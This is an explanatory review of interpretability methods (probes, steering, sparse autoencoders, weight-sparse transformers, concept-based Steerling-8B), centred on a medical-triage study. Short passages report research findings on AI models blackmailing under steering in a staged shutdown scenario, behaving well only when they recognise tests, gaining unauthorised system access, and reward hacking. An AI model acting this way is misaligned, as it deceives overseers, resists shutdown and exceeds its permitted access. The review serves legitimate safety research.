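At layer 23, the probe ranked a random hazard above a random benign message 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues subtract Qwen's 45% detection rate from this figure and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But 98.2% is a ranking score, not a share of hazards detected, so the difference has no clear meaning. Comparing detection rates is fairer. The probe classified about 385 of the 400 cases correctly, so even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%,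 well above Qwen's 73% on the more generous count.

It is less certain that the probe was detecting danger. The physician's invented messages supplied 132 of the 144 hazards, while real messages supplied 188 of the 256 benign cases. A rule that called every invented message a hazard and every real one benign would be right 80% of the time and catch 92% of the hazards without any medical knowledge. The probe was more accurate than that, so it must have also picked up something else. But a probe at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, scored 96%, which suggests that much of the signal was in the choice of words. These results show that hazards were easy to tell apart from benign cases in this collection, but not that Qwen understood them.

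### Editing the activations

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the list that reaches layer l, and Fₗ is what that layer computes from the list and information from earlier tokens. The researchers used three methods to change h at one layer, then let the remaining layers continue from the changed list.

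For a steering vector, they averaged the layer-23 activations over the 65 hazards Qwen had detected, did the same for the 79 it had missed, and subtracted the second average from the first. They scaled the result to a length of 1 to get a direction v. As the model wrote its answer, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations at the last token:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit.

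In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the same place in the other. Suppose one message produces a warning and another should but doesn't. If copying the layer-22 activations from the first run into the second makes the model warn, those activations contain something that influences the answer. Basu and colleagues used a looser version, adding the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards instead of copying activations from a particular case. This made their patching much like steering at a neighbouring layer.

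A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo superposition. It converts activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training penalises both the difference between h and ĥ and the total size of the features, and the second penalty pushes most features towards zero. For the earlier network that packed red, green and blue into two neurons, a successful sparse autoencoder would have three features, one for each colour. A researcher can then set a feature to a chosen value, rebuild the activations and put them back into the model. Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 14 and found that 3,695 of them were associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average level in detected hazards, and then to twice that level.

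| Edit to Qwen | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation patching, α = 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Activation patching, α = 5 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Steering vector, α = 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Steering vector, α = 10 | 19 | 4 | 15 |
| Random direction, α = 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random direction, α = 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

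The best edit raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 out of 144, or 56% of the total. Weak edits did no better than a push in a random direction. At a strength of 5, the steering vector had a net gain of 10 while the random direction made things worse, so the direction mattered. The researchers calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do less well on new patients. They also don't report how many benign cases became false alarms, which a push towards warnings could easily cause.

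Basu and colleagues also used the phrase list to decide which hazards counted as detected when they calculated the vector. If half of the "missed" group had really received a suitable answer, the vector may point partly towards phrases such as "call your doctor" rather than towards better judgement. They say the list doesn't bias their estimates because they applied it to steered and unsteered answers alike, but this doesn't address its effect on the vector.

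The sparse autoencoder result is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. The researchers trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active at once, which is not very sparse. The lack of any change in the outputs is also odd, because the edit replaced the model's activations with an imperfect copy. A bug that stopped the edit from reaching the model would produce the same result.

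The researchers also edited concepts in Steerling-8B, a language model built around readable concepts. The edits corrected 17 of 85 missed detections but lost 25 of 47 correct ones, and editing random concepts worked about as well.

### A direction that predicts without causing

An accurate probe can be useless for steering. Suppose a model represents each message with two activations, a and b, and warns the user if 2a − 1 is positive. Activation b tracks medical vocabulary, which helps the model predict later words but has no effect on the warning. A probe that computes b − 2 identifies every hazard:

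| Message | a | b | Probe: b − 2 | Warning score: 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard, detected | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Hazard, missed | 0 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Routine | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Adding 10 to b in the missed case raises the probe's score from 2 to 12 but leaves the warning score at −1. Adding 1 to a makes the model warn. The average hazard is at (0.5, 4) and the routine message is at (0, 0), so the direction from routine to hazardous lies almost entirely along b. The direction from missed to detected hazards is (1, 0), the change that makes the model warn. Basu and colleagues steered with a missed-to-detected direction, which in Qwen was about 60 degrees from the routine-to-hazardous direction.

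Even with the right direction, adding 1 to *a* for every message makes the model warn about the routine one too. A developer could apply the edit only when the probe detects a hazard, but then the probe's output could trigger the warning directly, without the edit.

Real models show the same pattern. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. Disabling features that both the probe and the model relied on changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Disabling the probe-only features mostly changed the probe's own reading. No one could have distinguished these groups using only the probe's weights. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), researchers could read from Gemma's activations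 whether an earlier gain or loss was final or only on paper, but pushing the activations along the direction that encoded this did not reliably change the risks the model chose to take.

### Why later layers can cancel an edit

An edit in the right direction can also fail because later layers can cancel it. Suppose one number in the residual stream is 10 and an edit raises it to 13. If a later layer keeps that number near 10, it will now add −3, removing the edit before the model produces a word. More generally, an edit that adds αv disappears if the later layers' outputs change by about −αv in total. Later layers can also bypass an edit. If a researcher changes only the last token, these layers can still use information from the earlier, unedited tokens to reach the original conclusion.

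Basu and colleagues say their sparse autoencoder edits did nothing because of this kind of compensation, but they didn't test that explanation. One test would be to compare the activations at each later layer with and without the edit. If the difference shrinks to nothing, the later layers have cancelled it. If the difference is still there at the last layer and the answer stays the same, the model probably doesn't use that direction for this answer.

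### Where editing has worked

Editing an ordinary model after training can work well. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a direction that shows which language a model is writing in. Adding this direction to the model's activations reliably switches it to another language. This worked across model families and sizes, although the best layer varied.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a closer parallel to the triage experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48% when the user first announced a harmful purpose. In 93% of these cases, the activations still marked the right answer more strongly than the wrong one. The researchers traced what kept that answer from reaching the output and adjusted a single feature, which raised accuracy to 93%. The edit removed a form of caution, so a reliable means of control is not necessarily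 a safety measure.

There is also evidence that editing can change something like a character trait. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers tested them in a staged scenario in which the model learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses, but strengthening one of the features made it blackmail the person. The other features had no effect, even though they responded to similar text.

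A simpler example from the same work shows why. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, it activated two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature fed into others for the numerical codes for colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue. So a feature can cause the answer to one question and be active during another without affecting the answer. Another model was only modestly better at guessing which of several similar features would have an effect when it was given information about what they fed into. Anthropic asks readers to treat these findings as preliminary.

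Steering has already helped researchers test a model before release. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have a misalignment rate of 0% because it recognised Anthropic's tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They used control to measure the model's behaviour more accurately, so the edit didn't need to be safe enough for everyday use.

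### What the successes have in common

Basu and colleagues chose their sparse autoencoder features by their association with hazards, whereas most of these researchers looked for what affected the output. OpenAI researchers took a similar approach to the latter with a misaligned model. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompts, ranked features by how much each seemed to contribute to the bad response over the good one, and used steering to test whether the top 100 caused misbehaviour.

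The successful edits were also easier. To make a model write French, a researcher can apply the same push to every input. A triage model needs a push on missed hazards but not on routine messages, and a fixed vector pushes equally on both. The errors on the 129 questions seem to have had one main cause, while the triage hazards fell into 18 categories and may have been missed for many reasons. The desperation experiment only had to show that the model's behaviour changed. Basu and colleagues also counted the correct answers they lost, which is the right standard for repairing a model in use.

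A method can also be better at changing a property than at detecting it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in open models steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide it instead. That is one reason some researchers prefer to reserve parameters for a capability during training, so that they can later remove the capability by deleting those parameters.

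### Internals in investigations of misbehaviour

When Anthropic investigates real misbehaviour, it mostly reads a model's internals rather than changing them. In September 2026, it assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated despite strong evidence that it wasn't. The investigators wanted to know whether the model's activations also represented the environment as simulated.

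They used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. One language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original. For 234 actions, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, but for 44 of these, the descriptions of its activations suggested the environment was real. The descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic calls this evidence only weakly suggestive. It puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions.

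Adding text did change the model's behaviour. When the investigators replayed parts of the incident with a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the assigned systems stopped it 90% of the time if it came just before the next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. These interventions needed no access to activations, but the reminder was not reliable control either, because it lost more than half its effect when given three turns earlier.

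### A probe as an alarm

Basu and colleagues suggest that a probe could flag likely errors for a person to review, instead of helping the model correct itself. This makes sense because a probe can flag an error without identifying its cause. In the example with two activations, b is a perfect alarm even though it is useless for steering. A false alarm also takes only a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a mistaken edit can make a correct answer wrong.

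About 6% of the real Medicaid messages contained a hazard. If a probe caught 90% of hazards and raised a false alarm on 5% of other messages, it would flag 54 hazards and 47 benign messages in every 1,000. A nurse would have to read about 100 messages, more than half of which would need action. The workload would be smaller if the nurse read only the flagged messages for which the model had given no warning.

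These rates should be considered optimistic until someone tests the probe on real messages alone. In a clinic, all the messages come from patients and staff, so recognising cases invented by physicians wouldn't help the probe find hazards. The real half of the collection had only 12 hazards, too few for a good estimate. A hospital should also compare the probe with an ordinary classifier trained on the text of the messages. The probe did almost as well on the model's earliest layer as on the best one, so such a classifier might work equally well without using the model's internals.

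Orgad and colleagues judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. By that standard, a working alarm would be actionable even if nobody could correct the model, so the triage paper's title is too strong.

AI companies are moving in the same direction. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how it is scored. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to more immediate safety work, including monitoring activations for misbehaviour that models don't mention in their reasoning.

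Human review suits triage, where a nurse can read a message before anyone acts on it. It is less suitable for a model that takes hundreds of actions an hour, where the alarm would have to pause the model automatically. Developers would also need to recheck the probe whenever they trained the model further. This kind of probe also depends on labelled examples, which nobody can provide for a danger they haven't thought of. Physicians had to judge all 400 cases before the researchers could build theirs.

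## Weight-sparse transformers: networks trained to have few connections

Basu and colleagues tried to correct a model that wasn't trained to be interpretable, so they had to search thousands of activations for ones worth editing. A developer could instead train a network with so few connections that people can trace them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small models of Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Some of the circuits they found were simple enough to draw in full, but the models needed at least 100 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

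### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and each neuron is connected to thousands of others. The researchers started with a dense model similar to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After each training step, they kept the weights in each matrix that were furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.7, 0.05 and −0.02 and they were keeping half, only 0.9 and −0.7 would remain. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step moves it far enough from zero.

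The researchers gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was left. At that level, a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs uses about 4,200 of its roughly 4.2 million possible connections. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many connections, so training a model to have few connections discourages superposition. The model has one dense component, a table that adjusts each prediction based only on the latest token. Without it, the model would use some of its few weights to memorise which tokens often follow each other.

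Unlike a probe, a zero weight also guarantees that no information passes along a particular connection, and anyone who has the weights can check that it is zero. But the developer has to keep enforcing the zeros during any further training, because ordinary training would make them nonzero again.

### Pruning a model down to one task

To look for circuits, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it has to decide from a file's name whether the program should open the file for reading or writing. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

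They then pruned the model separately for each task, removing as much as possible while it could still do the task. They describe what remains as nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention layer, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Every node gets a switch, and an algorithm adjusts the switches to minimise

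task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

where c sets the cost of keeping a node. A node that is off still outputs a number, but always the same one, its average over the training data. This is called mean ablation. The researchers usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or 86%, for the right answer.

The researchers mainly measure interpretability by the average number of edges in these circuits. A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so they also worked out three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these three are closer to best cases than to typical ones.

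### How the model closes a string

A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with. The model's circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses two neurons near the bottom of the network and one attention head higher up.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score s, and then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

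share of token i = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

Its output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. The nine edges are as follows:

| From | To | Edges | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for an opening double quote | Double-quote neuron | 1 | Activates the neuron |
| Channel for an opening single quote | Single-quote neuron | 1 | Activates the neuron |
| Both neurons | "Quote detector" channel | 2 | Positive for either kind of quote |
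| Both neurons | "Quote type" channel | 2 | Positive for double, negative for single |
| "Quote detector" channel | Key | 1 | Makes the quote easy to find |
| "Quote type" channel | Value | 1 | Supplies the information to copy |
| Value | Output channel | 1 | Favours the matching closing quote |

The detector and type channels each count as two nodes, one where the neurons write to the channel and one where the head reads from it. The two opening channels, the two neurons, the key, the value and the output bring the total to 11. The twelfth node is the query, which has no incoming edge because it is constant.

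Suppose the opening quote gets a score of 6 and nine other tokens get 0. The quote then receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. Suppose also that its value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and that the other tokens have a value of 0. The head then outputs 0.98 for a double quote or −0.98 for a single one, and the model closes the string with the matching mark. This works over any number of words in between, as long as their scores stay low enough.

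The circuit still works when the researchers switch off the rest of the model, and the model does badly at the task when they switch off only the circuit. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have understood this circuit by following these connections, without knowing the task in advance.

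### Predicting a failure on long lists

A flat list in Python ends with one closing bracket, but a nested list may end with two. The model estimates the nesting depth to predict which is needed. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention head with a query near zero weights all the tokens so far equally, so it outputs the average of this channel. If b of n tokens are opening brackets, the average is proportional to b/n. A second head makes the model predict two closing brackets if this average is above a threshold.

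Averaging is a poor way to count because the result also depends on how much text there is. Here is how the method would work with a threshold of 0.15, using made-up numbers:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Closing brackets predicted | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One | No |
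| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two | No |

The researchers used the circuit to predict both kinds of error and then produced them in the model. As they lengthened a nested list, the internal signal weakened and the unpruned model became less likely to give the right answer. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is the paper's best evidence that understanding a circuit is useful, because it let the researchers predict mistakes on inputs outside the original task. It supports transparency rather than control, since they used their understanding to cause errors and did not repair the model. The circuit was also less tidy than the one for strings, with 283 edges connecting its six channels to the rest of the network. The researchers left out some apparently redundant parts and rescaled others to compensate.

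The researchers have only partly explained how the model tracks a variable's type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it as a set or a string. When the variable appears again, another head uses the name to find that place and copies the type from it.

### Capability, size and computing cost

On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss, meaning the two predicted text about equally well. The sparse model needed far more computation to reach that loss.

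In a network of fixed size, more sparsity gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A developer can improve both by making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. Those weights are then spread over more possible connections, with fewer per neuron. Gao and colleagues compared models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and reported that it was still difficult to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues described the same limit.

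Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. One reason is that AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers. An H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 989 trillion operations a second this way and only about 60 trillion by other means. When the nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, the chip must either multiply the zeros too, using its fast circuits, or skip them, using its slow ones. Training also takes more computing because it calculates an update for every weight, including those at zero.

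Better software could recover some of this loss. But even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to carry each weight to the right place, so the researchers conclude that these models can't become as efficient as dense ones. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way. The claim that interpretability need not reduce capability comes from work on Steerling-8B, which has a different design.

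Some researchers think small, transparent models are worth building anyway. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by a member of the OpenAI team, argues that a fully understood GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. In the discussion of the post, a critic doubted that full understanding is possible, because a capable model learns more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The post also acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons in the sparse models are much less interpretable than those in the circuits, so most of the computation is still unexplained even in these small models.

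### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

If sparse models are too expensive to use, they might still help people understand the dense models in use. The OpenAI researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" between them at each layer. A bridge translates in both directions:

sparse activations ≈ f(dense activations)

dense activations ≈ g(sparse activations)

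During training, the researchers also ran hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other takes over from there. They rewarded predictions that matched the dense model's. This encourages the sparse model to carry out similar steps in the same order, rather than just reach the same answers.

The researchers then found a channel in the sparse model that recorded the type of quote. They changed its value from double to single and used the bridge to translate the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second edit to a channel that tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

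This offers a way to choose a steering direction by what it does in a circuit, which Basu and colleagues lacked. But the evidence is two hand-picked edits in a four-layer model, and the researchers did not count how many correct answers the edits might have made wrong. They suggest training bridged models on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, to save computing power. They would first need a set of examples that covers deception well.

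### A circuit for a nonsense task

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories in English, and the main result mostly held. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model that did the task equally well. On the third, which was to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other tasks.

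The researcher then tested whether pruning could find a circuit that wasn't there. In one of the real tasks, the model has to follow a man's name with "he" and a woman's with "she". The nonsense version required "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a pattern that a good model of English wouldn't follow. Pruning still produced a circuit that got this right more than 95% of the time, though it used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

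Pruning can do this because it selects from a huge number of combinations. Even with 1,000 nodes, there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to keep 30, and some of these may happen to produce almost any given simple behaviour. So finding a small circuit that performs a task doesn't prove that the full model performs it the same way.

The circuits for real tasks could be misleading too. One attention head in the pronoun circuit focused on the person's name in the full model, but attended equally to every token after pruning. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

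The most serious problem appeared when the researcher tried the circuits on new kinds of sentences. The task was to complete sentences like "when Mia was at the store, Peter urged" with the pronoun that matches the first name, in this case "her". In the examples used for pruning, one name was always male and the other female, so two rules worked: match the first name, or choose the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. On such sentences, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have been using the first rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that used the second rule and gave the right pronoun almost no probability, so anyone who trusted one of these circuits would have wrongly expected the full model to fail on these sentences.

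The author says that these results show problems with the pruning method but don't show whether sparse training is promising. The results may also overstate the problem in OpenAI's work, because the replication set pruned nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits, but the author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits would have had about 100 nodes. One proposed improvement is to switch off many different sets of the remaining nodes, including some chosen to disrupt the circuit, so that a circuit can't depend on one lucky combination.

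Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on some other input and check whether the model's performance stays the same. The bracket circuit has more support than its size alone would provide, because a prediction based on it, about long lists, held in the full model.

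### What a single weight does

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by not pruning. They asked whether, across all of the model's normal inputs, a short rule could describe when a single weight matters.

They set one nonzero weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied:

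recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_rule is the loss with the weight active only where the rule applies. A second figure, the inverse, is calculated in the same way but with the weight active only where the rule does *not* apply. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse, so a rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

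For example, suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. If the loss is 2.001 when the weight is active only where the rule applies, recovery is 0.9. If the loss is 2.008 when the weight is active everywhere else, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all tokens, which prevents "always" from counting as an explanation.

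The researchers tested the best rule for each weight on new text, and then more strictly on ten separate samples:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers' sparse Python model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from the replication | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model from the replication | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

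The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results. The two story models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Of the two, the sparse model did about six times as well. This result supports sparse training and doesn't rely on the pruning method that the replication criticised.

Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters are interpretable if the zeros are included, but this count is generous because about 99% of the weights are zero and do nothing. Weights with a large effect on the model did better, with roughly a quarter passing the strict test.

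Some failures may be due to the rules rather than the weights. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, which isn't enough to tell whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. When rules could also refer to the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83. These rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer.

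A neuron's incoming weights can show finer distinctions than the neuron itself. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers in general, but its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. This detail could matter for control because a developer who wanted to change how the model treats three-digit numbers could intervene more precisely.

### Cheaper ways to get sparse circuits

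By August 2026, researchers had a way to get sparse connections without training a model from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a weight matrix W from an existing dense model and approximate it as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This puts a set of intermediate units between the inputs and the outputs. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B, so researchers can trace or switch off each unit separately.

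They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small in this way and then adjusted the remaining weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. It needed far less text, 20.6 million tokens against 2.9 billion, but the method starts from a model that has already been trained. Only about 68% of the resulting model's weights were zero, and at 26.8 million nonzero weights it is still in the range where sparse training works.

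The units were also useful for editing. The researchers used one unit to make GPT-2 favour "down" more strongly over "left" when completing "The opposite of up is". For the same improvement, this edit changed the model's output on seven unrelated prompts less than a common fine-tuning method did. The largest model they tried was Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, but they replaced only one of its matrices. This shows that the method can run on a large model, but it doesn't show that anyone can now understand how such a model works.

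Another option is to limit the activations instead of the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and allowed only a few neurons in each layer to be active at once. Their main model allowed 8 of 8,192. They tested its neurons by having a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict which passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

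They also trained 35 models to measure the cost. If M is the width of the neuron layers relative to the rest of the network and K is the number of neurons allowed to be active, the loss is approximately

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers about 2.3 times wider offsets the increase. The formula comes from five-layer models of simple stories, so it may not hold for large models. If it did, the trade-off for readable neurons would be modest, although wider layers take more computation unless the developer can skip the inactive neurons.

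One circuit from this model completes the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". It has 11 neurons, including one that responds to hunger, and strongly reversing that neuron made "eat" much less likely. The researchers found the circuit by searching for a small group of neurons that preserved the answer when all the others were set to zero. The same kind of search produced the nonsense circuit in February, so this circuit also needs testing on sentences not used in the search.

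## Steerling-8B: a language model built around readable concepts

A sparse model has fewer connections to trace, but someone still has to work out what each neuron represents. Guide Labs, a start-up, instead chose about 33,000 human-readable concepts before training Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that it released in February 2026. It built the model so that anyone can calculate how much each concept adds to the score of a possible next word. Guide Labs says this design reduces capability only slightly and that such models become easier to understand as they grow, but almost all the evidence comes from the company.

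### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models for classification in 2020. Such a model first estimates a set of human-readable concepts, then makes its prediction from those estimates alone. A bird classifier, for example, might estimate wing colour and beak shape, then use them to name the species. If it mistakes a black wing for a brown one, a person can correct the estimate and get a new prediction.

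If the list of concepts leaves out something the model needs, the model can encode the missing information in its values for the listed concepts, which is called concept leakage. For example, a wing-colour estimate of 0.83 instead of 0.80 might pass information about the beak to the next stage. Later designs loosened the bottleneck to recover accuracy, and Aya Ismail, who co-founded Guide Labs, worked on versions that generate images or proteins instead of classifying things.

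A general language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and nobody has labelled trillions of words by hand, so Guide Labs automated the work. An existing language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, and the company grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "SQL Query Keywords" and "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". A smaller model then used this list to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

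In its June 2026 paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs reports checking whether the concepts made sense to people. It showed annotators the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, the annotators recognised a clear concept, and in 17% they found the words incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. The names are therefore reasonable summaries of the text they label. The study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it can't show that the model uses the concepts in the same sense.

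### From concepts to a token's score

Steerling-8B is a text diffusion model, like DiffusionGemma, and fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Its concept module would also work in an ordinary language model. In both kinds, the last layer produces a list of numbers h for each position, called the hidden state. A model normally takes the dot product of h with a list of weights W_y for each possible token y, and the result is that token's score. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

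h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ comes from the labelled concepts, û comes from about 101,000 "discovered" concepts that the model forms during training, and ε is the remainder. Each labelled concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a fixed direction Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of the products kᵢKᵢ. The discovered concepts work the same way, with activations uⱼ and directions Uⱼ. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts are active for any one token.

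The last step only multiplies and adds, so the score splits in the same way:

score of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Each term in the first sum is the contribution of one labelled concept. Suppose the model is advising a tenant and the next token could be "attorney":

| Source | Contribution to "attorney" | After suppressing tenancy law |
|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 2.0 | 0 |
| Formal advice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
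| Remainder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total score | 4.0 | 2.0 |

If the only other candidate is "friend", with a score of 3.0 and no contribution from tenancy law, the probability of "attorney" is e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 73%. Suppressing tenancy law reduces it to 27%. But if 2.0 of the score for "friend" also came from tenancy law, suppressing it would lower both scores equally and the probability would stay at 73%. So a concept can add a lot to a token's score without being the reason the model chose that token.

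The two concepts account for 2.5 of the original 4.0 points, or 62.5%. After the edit, the unlabeled remainder makes up three quarters of the score. It might contain more information about tenancy law, in which case the edit removed only part of the topic. Switching off both concepts would still leave 1.5 points that nobody can explain or adjust by concept.

The remainder also makes the calculation's exactness less impressive. Since ε is whatever is left over, the three parts would add up to h even if the concepts were random directions. In the June paper, Guide Labs recognises that a large remainder would leave the breakdown "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". The company discourages a large remainder by randomly dropping it during training, among other measures.

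Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the finished model's output. This figure counts labelled and discovered concepts together and adds up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs. If labelled concepts added 5 to a score, discovered concepts subtracted 4 and the remainder added 1, concepts would account for 90% by this measure, although the remainder is half of the final score of 2. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, reports a more direct test, in which removing the remainder had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

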